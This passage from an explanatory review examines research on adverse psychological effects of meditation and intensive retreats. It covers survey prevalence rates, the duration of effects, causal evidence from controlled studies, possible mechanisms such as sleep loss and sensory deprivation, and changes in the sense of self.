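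The answers are nevertheless fairly consistent. Schlosser and colleagues asked 1,232 people whether they had ever had "particularly unpleasant experiences" that they thought meditation might have caused, and gave anxiety, distorted thoughts and an altered sense of self as examples. 25.6% said yes. *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* reports that 22% of 1,370 regular meditators said yes to a similar question, and 13% described something the researchers classed as adverse. An earlier online survey of 342 meditators, *Unwanted effects* (Cebolla, Demarzo and colleagues, 2017), found unwanted effects in 25.4%. Vieten and colleagues asked 1,120 meditators specifically about disturbing feelings of fear, dread or terror during or just after meditation, and 32% had had them. Between a fifth and a third of meditators thus tend to say yes to a single broad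 question, but their experiences can range from one frightening evening to a breakdown.

A pooled rate of adverse events depends on which kinds of studies are combined and how they are weighted, so it isn't the risk that any actual meditator faces. In *Adverse Events in Meditation Practices and Meditation-Based Therapies*, Farias, Maraldi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 83 studies published between 1975 and 2019 and found an overall rate of 8.3%, with 3.7% in experimental studies and 33.2% in observational ones. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 59 of 2,673 people in the experimental studies had an adverse event, as did 1,012 of 4,023 in the observational studies. Adding these people together without weighting the studies gives 16%, about twice the published rate.

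*Meditation-related psychological adverse effects, challenging, unpleasant, and negative experiences* (2026), a review, describes these experiences as relatively prevalent and attributes much of the variation in published rates to differences in terminology, definitions and assessment criteria. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, the plan for a study that would follow meditators over time, states that current evidence on regular practice comes from one-time surveys, which are vulnerable to faulty memory and self-selection.

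### What the numbers show about retreats

The 2026 review also associates intensive practice with a higher incidence of adverse effects. But direct evidence from retreats is scarce, and the most-cited figure is more than thirty years old. In *Adverse effects of meditation*, Shapiro (1992) studied 27 people at a vipassana retreat who had meditated for a little over four years on average. He asked them about their past experience of meditation, then questioned them again one month and six months after the retreat. Seventeen of the 27 (63%) reported at least one adverse effect, and two (7.4%) reported profound ones. According to Baer and colleagues, those two became disoriented and depressed and stopped meditating. Overall, the group reported significantly more positive effects than negative ones.

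This figure includes some adverse effects from earlier practice, so it is not quite a rate per retreat. The participants had kept meditating for years, so the sample did not include people who had quit early. If difficulties mainly affect beginners, a study of first-timers might find more of them. Shapiro divided his participants into three groups by length of practice, averaging about one and a half, four and nine years, and found no significant difference in adverse effects. But with about nine people in each group, he could have detected only a very large difference.

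The sample is also too small to show how common profound effects are. Two cases in 27 people give a 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, of 0.9% to 24.3%. At the bottom of that range, a retreat for 50 people would usually have no profound cases, and at the top, it would have about 12. The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that these 27 people were typical of retreat participants. Estimating a rate of about 7% to within two percentage points would take more than 600 participants.

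Goldberg and colleagues' survey provides a little more evidence. Only 30 of its 434 participants had ever been on a residential retreat. The published correlation between retreat attendance and impairment implies that meditation had impaired seven of those 30 at some point in their lives, compared with 39 of the other 404. For impairment lasting more than a day, the implied numbers are four of the 30 and 22 of the 404. Both rates were more than twice as high among retreat-goers, but with so few of them, the difference could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

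In the larger survey by Schlosser and colleagues, 63.5% of participants had been on a retreat, and they were more likely than the others to report a particularly unpleasant experience. The question covered all of the participants' meditation, so the 25.6% who reported such an experience is a rate for regular meditators, not for retreats.

The table converts the main results into people per 1,000. Only Shapiro's study followed people after a retreat.

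| Source | Participants | Outcome | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | 27 retreat participants | Any adverse effect, including from earlier practice | 630 |
| | | Profound adverse effect | 74 |
| Van Dam and colleagues | 886 meditators in general | Adverse effect on the 30-item checklist | 584 |
| | | Challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 314 |
| | | Impaired functioning | 91 |
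| Goldberg and colleagues | 434 people who had tried meditation | Any effect on the 11-item checklist | 500 |
| | | Impaired functioning | 106 |
| | | Impaired for a month or more | 12 |
| Schlosser and colleagues | 1,232 regular meditators | Particularly unpleasant experience | 256 |
| Britton and colleagues | 96 people on an eight-week course | Impaired for more than a month | about 60 |

None of these studies gives a rate of psychosis on retreats. Jönhagen and colleagues report that about 18% of the adverse events in Farias and colleagues' review were psychotic or delusional symptoms. That is a share of reported events, not of meditators, and doctors are more likely to write up a case of psychosis than a week of low mood.

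Jönhagen and colleagues also cite an estimate of 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year in the general population. At that rate, 100,000 people would have fewer than one new case in ten days (26.6 × 10 ÷ 365 = 0.73). Even if retreats multiplied this risk many times, most teachers could work for years without seeing a case. Researchers would need records from a very large number of stays to measure any increase. They would also have to count diagnosed illness separately from isolated symptoms, because 5.5% of people without a psychotic disorder reported psychotic symptoms in a British study.

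### How long the effects last

Most adverse effects of meditation seem to be short. Of every 1,000 people in Goldberg and colleagues' survey, about 300 had adverse effects that lasted a week at most, and another 94 had effects that lasted up to a month. But 35 had effects that lasted between a month and a year, and 65 had effects that lasted a year or longer. The researchers reported that 10.4% had effects lasting a month or more, which is slightly above the sum of the last two groups and about twice what they had predicted.

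More people reported effects lasting a year or more than effects lasting between a month and a year, which is surprising. Perhaps an effect that lasts beyond the first month tends to persist. But some people may have chosen "1 year or longer" for a problem that came back now and then over years of practice, rather than one that continued for a year. Duration also varied by symptom. Anxiety was the most common effect, but only about one in 23 of the people who reported it said it had lasted a year or more, compared with one in six for difficulty sleeping.

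Long-lasting impairment was much rarer than long-lasting symptoms. Forty-six of the 434 participants said meditation had impaired their ability to function, usually only somewhat and often for no more than a day. Five (1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.7%) said the impairment had lasted at least a month, and two of those said a year or longer. Later papers sometimes confuse the two measures. Jönhagen and colleagues, for example, describe the 10.4% rate of long-lasting symptoms as the rate of negative impact lasting over a month, but it includes people who had headaches or sensitive hearing for that long and carried on as usual.

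Britton and colleagues' figure of 6% for impairment lasting more than a month is about five times Goldberg and colleagues' figure, even though it covers a single eight-week course rather than a lifetime of meditation. Britton and colleagues' participants were taking a form of therapy, and an interviewer asked them about their experiences in detail, whereas Goldberg and colleagues' participants filled in a short online form. The 6% also represents only about six people. It seems reasonable to think that between one and six in 100 meditators have had their functioning impaired for a month or more, but the evidence doesn't narrow the range further.

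For comparison, Baer and colleagues cite a survey of people who had received psychological treatment from the National Health Service in England and Wales, in which 5.2% reported lasting bad effects from the treatment. Fewer than a fifth of the people sent the survey returned it, and people in treatment are usually unwell to begin with. Goldberg and colleagues caution that such comparisons can mislead until studies measure harm the same way in both settings. Still, the rate of lasting harm from ordinary meditation doesn't appear to be vastly different from the rate for talking therapies.

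These surveys included no question about whether an effect ended when the retreat did. Many of Shapiro's participants described their unpleasant experiences as temporary, and some saw them as opportunities to learn. Lindahl and colleagues sought out meditators who had had difficulties. Of these, 88% said the difficulties had carried over into daily life beyond the retreat or practice session, and many had symptoms for years. People whose difficulties ended soon after a retreat had less reason to volunteer, so the interviews can't show what share of retreat participants have lasting effects.

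In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, 88% of people who reported difficult experiences were glad they had practised, almost the same share as in the whole sample. This may mean that most of these experiences were minor, or that people thought the benefits outweighed the harm. It doesn't rule out serious harm in a few cases, because a person can be glad of ten years of practice even if it once left them unable to work for a month.

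## Does the retreat cause the harm, and through which of its features?

Someone who falls ill on a retreat might have fallen ill that week at home, or might have been so vulnerable that any hard week would have made them ill. To test these explanations, researchers need to know what happens to similar people who are not on a retreat.

### Could it be coincidence?

Coincidence can account for many of the milder troubles. In any group of several hundred people, some will have a panic attack or a run of bad nights within ten days, and if they are on a retreat, they may blame the meditation. Even delusion-like ideas are fairly common. Solomonova and colleagues cite estimates that 10% to 30% of people in non-clinical populations have them.

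First episodes of psychotic disorder are much rarer, so fewer cases are needed to make coincidence implausible. At the general population rate, 100,000 people on ten-day courses (about 2,740 person-years) would have only 0.73 new cases on average by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, the probability of three or more chance cases is about 4%, and of four or more, less than 1%. Four first episodes among 100,000 students would therefore be strong evidence that something about the courses, or the people who take them, raises the risk.

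Some people become obviously ill only after they get home. Including the month after the course raises the period to 40 days per person and the expected number of cases to 2.9. Chance would then become an unlikely explanation at about seven cases.

Nobody can compare these predictions with an observed number, because no known register links retreat attendance to psychiatric diagnoses. A country with national health records could produce that number by matching the records with its retreat centres' booking lists. Researchers would also have to adjust the prediction for who attends, because young adults have more first episodes than the general population and some centres turn away applicants with a psychiatric history.

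Repeated episodes in one person are harder to attribute to chance. The man in Nepal who became psychotic on two retreats had been well for the nine years between them. If he had been going to relapse once at a random time in those nine years, the chance of it happening during his twenty-day programme was about 0.6% (20 ÷ 3,285). Psychiatrists are more likely to publish a coincidence like this than a relapse in an ordinary week, so the evidence is weaker than this figure implies, though the timing still counts against pure chance.

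### Retreat participants compared with people at home

The best controlled evidence about retreats comes from an Israeli study, *The Effects of Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Training on Mental Health*, which compared 89 adults who had registered for six-day insight retreats with 46 controls. The researchers preregistered the study. They picked the controls from 543 people in the same meditation community and matched them to the retreat participants on age and lifetime meditation experience. The average age was about 34, and 56% were women.

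Both groups filled in questionnaires at the start and again two weeks after the retreat. An earlier version of *The Effects of Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Training on Mental Health* lists seven scales, covering well-being, positive and negative mood, emotion regulation, repetitive negative thinking, brooding, depression and anxiety. Compared with the controls, retreat participants improved significantly in well-being, negative mood, repetitive negative thinking, brooding and depression. Being in the retreat group accounted for 4% to 8% of the variation in these outcomes, which the researchers consider comparable to the benefit of an eight-week mindfulness course. Anxiety is not among the outcomes that improved significantly.

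Average improvement could hide a minority who got worse, so the researchers also counted reliable deterioration, a worsening too large for a scale's measurement error to explain. The share of people who deteriorated was the same or lower in the retreat group. This was also true among participants who already had clinically elevated depression or anxiety, the people one would most expect a retreat to harm. Hadash, Dar and Bernstein (2025) summarize the study as finding no evidence of adverse effects related to the retreats.

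That conclusion is reasonable for depression and anxiety two weeks after a six-day retreat. It is much less secure for the severe harms in the case reports, because none of the seven scales measures hallucinations, delusions or mania. A manic person might even appear to benefit, since the well-being questionnaire measures how cheerful, active and vigorous people have felt. The shopkeeper who came home from his course talking without pause might have scored very well on it.

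The sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 89 people had become psychotic, the true risk could still be about one in 30. If the risk per person is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)⁸⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.3%. If the true rate were one in 100, a study of this size would find no cases 41% of the time. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, researchers would have to follow about 3,000 people without seeing a case. But finding no cases among 89 people would be informative about more common harms. If profound adverse effects occurred in 7.4% of participants, as in Shapiro's small study, a sample of 89 should include six or seven people with them.

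The two groups also differed in that everyone in the retreat group had chosen to go, perhaps when they felt ready or when life was unusually hard. Someone who signs up at a low point will often feel better a few weeks later even without a retreat. Matching the groups on age and experience does not remove this difference, and only random assignment would.

The team's trial registration appears to be the University of Haifa's *The Influence of Mindfulness Meditation Retreat on Attention to Internal Experience*, which has nearly the same numbers of participants and the same scales. It lists attention tasks as the main outcomes and mental health scales as secondary ones. The exclusion criteria cover age, language, equipment and other recent retreats, but not psychiatric history. If the researchers did admit people with such a history, the absence of extra deterioration is more reassuring, though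 the retreat centre may have done some screening itself.

The same team compared unusual and intense experiences in 96 people on six-day retreats and 47 matched controls (Hadash, Veksler and colleagues, 2024, *Peak Experiences During Insight Mindfulness Meditation Retreats*). Seventeen kinds of experience, mostly pleasant ones such as deep peace or a moment of sudden insight, were more common on retreat. Fourteen others, mostly unpleasant ones such as flashbacks and overwhelming sadness, occurred at similar rates in both groups. A survey of retreat participants alone would have recorded the flashbacks as a possible effect of meditation, because it would not have shown that similar people at home had them too.

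But similar rates in groups this small do not rule out a real difference. If an experience happened to 5% of people at home and 10% of people on retreat, a comparison of 96 people with 47 would miss the difference about four times out of five. Two weeks later, retreat participants rated the effects of most of the unpleasant experiences as more beneficial than harmful. They may have been inclined to think well of something they had just given up a week for, and two weeks is too short to show whether their opinion would last.

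The samples in the two papers evidently overlap, and the paper with mental health scores at follow-up has seven fewer retreat participants. If any of those seven were missing because they were too unwell to answer, the true rate of deterioration was higher than the reported rate.

### Why low-dose programmes do not settle the matter

Larger and better-controlled studies exist for much gentler kinds of meditation. The second of Beloborodova and colleagues' two trials of a meditation app had an unplanned comparison group, because payment did not depend on using the app. Of the 396 people who completed the final questionnaire, 16 had taken only the app's lessons on well-being, and another 31 had done only a five-minute introductory meditation. These 47 people did not differ significantly from the rest in how often they reported adverse experiences or in how often their depression or anxiety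 worsened.

About 42% of the whole sample attributed at least one symptom on the checklist to meditation. The published effect size implies that the 47 people who had meditated for five minutes or not at all differed from the others by only about four percentage points, so around four in ten of them also attributed a symptom to it. They were distressed when they joined, and many were probably blaming the app for feelings they already had. The same mistake may explain much of the high totals that checklists produce in other surveys.

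Beloborodova and colleagues suggest in their abstract that meditation practice did not cause the adverse experiences. In their discussion, they conclude only that at least some of the experiences had other sources, and this comparison can't support a stronger claim. Nobody assigned the 47 non-meditators to avoid meditation. Someone who felt dreadful during the five-minute introduction might have given up at once and been counted as a non-meditator, which would hide a real effect. If meditation doubled the rate of distressing experiences from 5% to 10%, a comparison of groups this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. Two of the published effect sizes are also far too large to fit their P values, so there is probably a reporting error. The trial also excluded anyone with a history of psychosis or mania.

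Randomized trials provide firmer evidence. Beloborodova and colleagues cite three trials of digital programmes, each with 343 to 2,315 participants, in which people assigned to meditate were less likely to get worse than people on a waiting list. Center for Healthy Minds (2026), the University of Wisconsin institute whose researchers took part in the work, reports a meta-analysis of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, an eight-session course for people prone to depression. The team reanalysed data on 1,258 individual patients from nine randomized trials and found no evidence that the course made depressive symptoms more likely to worsen. In some secondary analyses, the risk was lower than with other treatments, including antidepressants.

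These patients were in partial or full remission. For people whose depression has resisted treatment, *Efficacy and Moderators of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy in Difficult-to-Treat Depression* (Barnhofer, Niemi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the course is effective and safe, though no better than other active psychological treatments. The American Mindfulness Research Association reports that few patients in that analysis reliably deteriorated, whether or not they took the course. *Negative effects of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy* (Niemi, Michalak and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a broader meta-analysis of harm, says that comparative evidence on clinically relevant harm in these patients is lacking.

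The trials make it unlikely that modest amounts of meditation, taught in a course, leave the average participant more depressed. They don't show that retreats are equally safe, mainly because the doses are so different. Students in Beloborodova and colleagues' first trial were asked to meditate for twenty minutes a day for two weeks, or four hours and forty minutes in total. Someone on a ten-day Goenka course meditates for longer than that by late afternoon on the first day. Retreats also add silence, early rising and light meals, which aren't part of an app. If a risk begins only above a certain amount of meditation, or only when several of these strains combine, low-dose trials would not detect it however many people took part.

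In a study of more than 2,150 people who took an eight-week stress-reduction course, Matthew Hirshberg's team found that participants did not come to more harm than untreated controls on any measure. But in *Research Suggests Common Mindfulness Program Unlikely to Cause Harm* (Center for Healthy Minds, 2020), Hirshberg warns against using these findings to draw conclusions about intensive practice, or using harm on retreats to draw conclusions about short courses. Clinicians who use mindfulness with psychotic patients are also cautious about the dose. According to Solomonova and colleagues, these programmes keep meditation to about ten minutes at a time and do not require it as homework. They also report that fewer than half of the trials have actively measured adverse effects.

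### Surveys that seem to disagree about retreats

Among American meditators, Van Dam and colleagues found more functional impairment in people who had been on a retreat. A survey of more than 3,000 people seems to point the other way. In it, Matthew Sacchet of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues looked for predictors of altered states of consciousness, such as out-of-body experiences or changes in how large things seem. Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn’t* reports that retreats had little effect on the overall frequency of these states, a result Sacchet called "almost completely unexpected". Time spent practising outside retreats mattered more, and it also predicted greater distress afterwards. The strongest predictors of altered states were attempts at magical or occult practice, past use of psychedelics and contemplation of mysteries.

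The surveys may be compatible because few people go on retreats, so even a large effect on those who go would barely change the rate in the whole population. Suppose that 3% of a population had been on a retreat, and that this doubled their lifetime chance of an altered state from 45% to 90%. The rate in the whole population would rise only from 45% to a little over 46%.

The surveys also differed in whether they measured altered states, which can be blissful, or impairment, such as being unable to work for a fortnight, which can happen without an altered state. Retreats might leave the number of altered states unchanged but make them harder to cope with, since a frightened participant is short of sleep and can't ring a friend. People who go on retreats also tend to practise a lot at home. If a statistical model adjusts for home practice, its estimate of the effect of retreats leaves out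 any effect they have by getting people to practise every day.

Direct comparisons suggest that retreats increase unusual experiences in those who attend. Hadash and colleagues found this for the 17 mostly pleasant experiences in their study. Staloch (2023), in *Study finds meditation retreats can lead to profound changes in consciousness*, reports a similar finding by Anthony Zanesco and colleagues among experienced meditators.

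### Psychiatric history and trauma

People who had a mental disorder before they took up meditation are more likely to have a particularly unpleasant experience with it. In *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, their odds of having one were 1.63 times those of other meditators, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 2.12. If 20% of people without a previous disorder had such an experience, about 29% of people with a previous disorder would. This comparison includes unpleasant experiences of every severity, and 122 of the roughly 300 people who reported one described it as mild and without consequences. Only 15 described effects that were lasting, life-threatening or serious enough for hospital care, which is too few to show whether psychiatric history predicts the worst outcomes.

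Existing distress was also the main predictor in Beloborodova and colleagues' first trial. Each additional standard deviation in a student's initial depression score was associated with 2.4 times the odds of reporting more frequent adverse experiences. Anxiety, loneliness and a habit of avoiding unwanted feelings had similar associations, but the number of minutes a student meditated did not predict adverse experiences. Depression and anxiety were not consistent predictors across both trials. Only loneliness and doubts about meditating or practical obstacles to it clearly predicted adverse experiences in both.

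Trauma was a risk factor in the interviews, and childhood trauma also predicted adverse effects in research on mindfulness courses for depression. In a 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues, trauma history and symptoms predicted distress during a single brief sitting (listed in *Scientific Articles* by Cheetah House, an organization Britton founded to support meditators in difficulty).

In Solomonova and colleagues' sample, psychiatric and trauma histories were no more common among meditators with delusion-like ideas than among the others, but everyone in the sample had experienced difficulties of some kind. The comparison can therefore show that a psychiatric history doesn't predict which difficulty a troubled meditator will have, but not whether it makes difficulties more likely.

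A retreat can still be a cause of harm even if the people it harms were already vulnerable. Vulnerability would rule out the retreat as a cause only if vulnerable people became ill just as often at home. The Israeli study suggests that this is the case for depression and anxiety, since participants with elevated symptoms were no more likely to deteriorate than similar people who stayed away. There is no such comparison for psychosis and mania. Researchers can't ethically send people with a history of psychosis on a long retreat to test this, so the evidence will probably have to come from health records.

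### Which features of a retreat could do harm?

A retreat changes many parts of a person's life at once. She turns her attention inward, but she also sleeps less, eats less, sits still, sees and hears little that is new, stops talking to people, and listens every evening to a teacher's account of the mind. A comparison between people on retreat and people at home can't separate the effects of these changes.

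Retreat conditions are not necessary for every kind of harm, since some people get into difficulty without going on a retreat. The young man who felt unreal after every YouTube meditation was living at home, and four of the 33 people with delusion-like ideas had only a daily practice when their difficulties began. These people presumably still ate dinner and talked to their families. Retreat conditions could still make harm more frequent or more severe.

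**Sustained attention to inner experience.** Paying attention to one's own mind for a long time could do harm by bringing up feelings and memories that a person usually avoids, without the distractions that normally interrupt them. Beloborodova and colleagues suggest that beginners may become more aware of painful experiences before they have learned to accept them. In a study that did not involve meditation, *Effects of rumination and distraction on naturally occurring depressed mood*, Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow (1993) had people spend eight minutes either thinking about their feelings and character or picturing places and objects. People who were already depressed felt worse after thinking about themselves and better after the distraction. The task made no difference to the mood of people who were not depressed.

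Their task resembles rumination more than insight practice, and participants in the Israeli retreats brooded less afterwards. Inner attention may therefore help people who can observe a painful thought and let it pass, and harm those who get caught up in it. The amount of meditation may matter too. Schlosser and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which meditators with longer sessions were more likely to report unwanted effects.

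One research group has separated meditation from the rest of a retreat. *What Meditation Retreats Really Do to Your Mind and Body* (Creswell and Hadash, 2026) describes a three-day residential study of unemployed adults near Pittsburgh. Half learned mindfulness meditation, and the other half followed a relaxation programme in another wing of the same building. Both groups handed in their phones and had a skilled teacher, gentle stretching, support from other participants and the same hours of training. A difference between them would come from the meditation, not from the quiet or the break from daily life. The researchers designed the study to look for benefits, and three days may be too short for serious harm, but the same design would work for ten days or a month.

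Sleep loss is the best-supported explanation for psychotic symptoms on the harshest retreats. Tired people are more anxious and perceive things less reliably, and a few short nights can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. In *Disrupting Sleep*, Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2018) restricted 68 volunteers to four hours of sleep a night for three nights and compared their symptoms with those after normal sleep. Short sleep increased paranoia, hallucinations and disorganized thinking, but not grandiosity. The effects were far milder than a psychotic illness, but the sleep restriction was similar to that on the twenty-day programme in Nepal and lasted only three nights.

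A Goenka course allows up to six and a half hours in bed, which many people manage on in ordinary life. When a participant stops sleeping altogether, the sleeplessness may be an early symptom of mania as well as a cause of it, and a case report can't always show which came first.

**Reduced food.** Hunger makes people irritable and weak, and low blood sugar can cause confusion. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (Keys et al., 1950) describes the classic Minnesota experiment, in which 36 healthy men ate about half their normal food for 24 weeks and lost around a quarter of their weight. Many became depressed, withdrawn and obsessed with food. Skipping dinner for ten days is much milder and seems unlikely to cause psychosis by itself, but it could add to the strain on someone who is already sleepless and afraid.

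**Immobility.** A hand that rests in the same position for an hour sends the brain little new information about where it is. A meditator may lose track of its outline or feel that it isn't hers, which may frighten her if nobody has told her to expect it. Sitting still also hurts, and it prevents exercise, a common way to relieve agitation. There is little evidence that immobility alone causes serious psychological harm. Volunteers in bed-rest studies for space agencies lie down for weeks, and psychosis is not a recognized result, but they can read, watch films and talk.

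**Sensory reduction.** When the senses provide less information, the brain seems to rely more on its own expectations and to treat faint or random signals as meaningful. Solomonova and colleagues note that sensory deprivation can produce hallucinations, distorted perception and delusions, and can make people more sensitive to what they do perceive. In the best-known experiment (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954, *Effects of decreased variation in the sensory environment*), students lay on a bed around the clock wearing translucent goggles and cuffs over their hands. Many began to see things that weren't there, from simple patterns to whole scenes.

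People on retreat can look at trees, hear birds and taste their lunch, but they spend ten hours a day with little to look at, trying to hold their attention on the breath or some other narrow object. Meditation may therefore add to the sensory deprivation caused by the building itself. Sensory deprivation could explain lights and visions better than it explains fear or a lasting loss of pleasure.

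**Social isolation.** Other people comfort us and also correct our mistakes. Someone who suspects that the evening talk contained a private message would normally mention it to a friend, who would look puzzled. In silence, the idea can grow for days. Solomonova and colleagues cite research linking social deprivation to distress and hallucinations. They also cite an increase in psychotic symptoms during the isolation of the COVID-19 pandemic.

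Prisons provide a stronger test of the effects of isolation. *A longitudinal study of prisoners on remand* (Andersen, Sestoft and colleagues, 2000) followed Danish prisoners awaiting trial. Of those in solitary confinement, 28% developed a psychiatric disorder, compared with 15% of the others. Most of these disorders were depression or reactions to stress. Psychosis was rare and was not related to solitary confinement, which is evidence against isolation alone causing psychosis on retreats. Prisoners also have much more to worry about than meditators, who choose to be silent and are surrounded by other people.

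Being around other meditators may help prevent unwanted effects, even if nobody talks. In the survey that Schlosser and colleagues cite, these effects were more likely when people practised alone than in a group. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* also mentions some evidence that adverse effects are more frequent after the initial instruction ends, when many people have little support from teachers or fellow meditators.

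**Teaching.** A teacher's description of what may happen affects what students notice and how they interpret it. A student who expects the self to dissolve may look for signs of it, and may welcome a feeling of detachment that she would otherwise have seen a doctor about. Another student may stay calm through a wave of fear because the teacher said it might come.

Orne and Scheibe (1964) showed in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects* that expectation can produce the supposed effects of sensory deprivation. Twenty men each spent four hours alone in an ordinary, well-lit room. Ten first met an experimenter in a white coat, signed an alarming release form and were told about a panic button. The other ten were told they were controls. The first group showed many more of these effects, although nobody had been deprived of anything. This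 result also casts some doubt on the older deprivation experiments, whose volunteers may have known what to expect.

Buddhist teaching dwells on mortality, and it may well have supplied the theme of some meditators' delusion-like ideas. Nine of the 33 meditators in Solomonova and colleagues' sample had such ideas about death or dying, whereas fewer than 1% of psychotic patients have the classic delusion of being dead. The comparison is inexact because few of the meditators believed that they had died. It is much less clear that teaching makes a delusion more likely.

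Researchers could test each feature by changing it for half of the participants on the same retreat and leaving everything else alone.

| Feature | Usual condition | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner attention | Insight meditation | Guided relaxation on the same timetable |
| Sleep | Six and a half hours in bed | Eight hours in bed |
| Food | Fruit and tea in the evening | A full dinner |
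| Immobility | Long sittings | Short sittings, with walking in between |
| Sensory reduction | A plain hall, eyes closed | A varied outdoor setting, eyes open |
| Isolation | Silence throughout | An hour of conversation each evening |
| Teaching | The traditional talks | The same instructions with a neutral explanation |

Every comparison condition is gentler than the usual one or about equally demanding, so these trials would not expose anyone to more strain than they had already signed up for. The main difficulty is that they would need many participants. Detecting a fall in some adverse effect from 10% to 5% would take about 435 people in each group, and a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300. Researchers could need fewer participants overall if they tested several features at once, giving some people more sleep, some an evening conversation, some both and some neither. This would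 also show whether one strain worsens the effect of another. For example, an extra hour and a half in bed might help people much more when they have no chance to talk over a strange idea at dinner.

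## Do retreats lastingly change people's values and sense of self?

People often say that a retreat changed them, which can mean at least four things. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, quote a Zen student who was raking leaves when he felt that the rake, the ground, the trees and the sky were all him. If the feeling had faded by dinner, it was a passing altered state. If he still felt no firm edge between himself and the trees a year later, his felt sense of self had changed. He might also have come to believe that separate selves are an illusion. If he gave up his job to work with refugees, or stopped caring how his children were doing, his values had changed. Any of these can happen without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the rest.

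### Six changes in the sense of self

Of the 68 meditators interviewed for the Varieties of Contemplative Experience project, 49 described at least one change in their sense of self. For 39 of the 49, the change first appeared on a retreat. Lindahl and Britton sorted these changes into six kinds, and 32 people had more than one kind.

Some changes affected the *narrative self*, the story people tell about who they are. One Zen student noticed that he was cleaning a sink because a good Buddhist would, and then spent the day seeing how everything else he did supported the same story. He found this deflating and sad. A woman forgot her own name on a retreat. Afterwards, when people mentioned an ice cream they liked, she could not understand how they knew they liked it.

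*Ownership* is the sense that one's thoughts, feelings and body are one's own. One woman lost this sense of her thoughts on a retreat and felt "an immense freedom", because ideas about herself now seemed to be just thoughts that came and went. A man who lost it for his body could feel a hand, but it didn't feel like his. He was sure that this was not an insight into selflessness, because it lacked the clarity he associated with such insights.

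*Agency* is the sense of being the one who acts. During walking meditation, one woman suddenly knew that nobody was walking. A moment later she felt proud of having realized it, and her usual self was back. The woman who had forgotten her name lost her sense of agency in a more frightening way. She stopped on a staircase and wondered who had made her climb it.

Changes in *embodiment* affected where people felt they were. A man in the Tibetan tradition felt his awareness drop from his head into his heart, and his suffering eased greatly. A mother of two young children felt that she was eight to ten inches to the right of her body and could not get back in. For a year she put the children to bed and kissed them goodnight, but felt nothing for them. Her case shows how a change in the sense of self can affect what a person cares about, even when her behavior stays the same.

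The man with the rake had a change in the *boundaries* between himself and the world. Another man found that other people's emotions seemed to get inside him, which hurt. The last kind of change was a loss of the *basic self*, the bare sense of existing as someone to whom things happen. One woman froze in terror on a two-block walk home after a retreat where the talk was all about "no-self". She felt that she had no shadow and that nobody could really see her, and she had agoraphobia for the next nine years.

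| Kind of change | People reporting it | Distressed | Impaired | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative self | 15 | 8 (53%) | 8 (53%) | 7 (47%) |
| Ownership | 10 | 4 (40%) | 3 (30%) | 6 (60%) |
| Agency | 15 | 6 (40%) | 6 (40%) | 9 (60%) |
| Embodiment | 16 | 9 (56%) | 7 (44%) | 7 (44%) |
| Boundaries | 34 | 12 (35%) | 8 (24%) | 22 (65%) |
| Basic self | 14 | 9 (64%) | 7 (50%) | 5 (36%) |
| Any of these | 49 | 27 (55%) | 22 (45%) | 22 (45%) |

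Boundary changes were the most common kind and the least troublesome. People whose life story or basic sense of existing had changed fared worst, and about half of them became less able to function. But most people had several kinds of change at once, so we can't tell from the table which kind caused the harm.

The number of kinds of change a person reported predicted impairment, with a correlation of 0.35. With only 49 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.6. The observed correlation may also be inflated, because people who were more impaired would probably say more about their experience, giving the coders more changes to find. None of the other factors Lindahl and Britton tested, including psychiatric history, trauma and whether the change began on a retreat, predicted distress or impairment.

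Lindahl and Britton quote the philosopher Miri Albahari on an old Buddhist hope, that an enlightened person could lose all sense of a bounded identity and stay healthy. Albahari thinks this is possible but admits that defenders of the idea must show how. In the interviews, broader losses of the sense of self tended to go with more impairment. Still, 22 of the 49 people were neither distressed nor impaired by changes that would alarm many psychiatrists, and the share is presumably higher among meditators who were not recruited for their difficulties.

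Meditators also disagreed about what such changes meant. All six kinds struck some people as Buddhist insights, while others described similar experiences as illness. Some changed their minds, for instance when a frightening change became stable and they could control it. In interviews with 13 meditators that Galante and Childs-Fegredo published in 2026, the meaning of an intense experience was immediately clear to some, but for most it became clearer over time through conversation with other people. A meditator's beliefs a year after a retreat may therefore depend partly on who they could talk to afterwards.

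Beliefs can also worsen a change in someone's sense of self. *I Do Not Exist* (Pickering, 2019) describes a patient with depersonalization who had a psychotic episode at a Buddhist retreat, and discusses how people can misunderstand the teaching of non-self. Someone who takes it to mean that she doesn't exist may see no reason to resist the feeling that she isn't there.

### Mystical-type experiences

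Psychologists call an experience mystical-type if it involves a sense of unity with everything, great joy or peace, and a loss of the ordinary sense of time and space. People often say that words can't describe it. They may also feel they have learned something true, a feature psychologists call noetic quality.

To measure such experiences, Vieten and colleagues adapted a 30-item questionnaire used in studies of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. In their survey, unusual experiences happened mostly when people were alone, and only 14% happened at retreats. But most meditators spend few days on retreat and many never go, so the 14% figure doesn't show that retreats are a poor setting for these experiences.

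Anthony Zanesco and colleagues compared experienced meditators on a month-long insight retreat with similarly experienced meditators at home. Both groups completed a 100-item questionnaire about states of consciousness and a mystical experience scale twice, three weeks apart. By the end, the people on retreat reported more profound insights, powerful emotions and unusual perceptions. They also scored higher on inner unity, transcendence, sacredness, joy and noetic quality.

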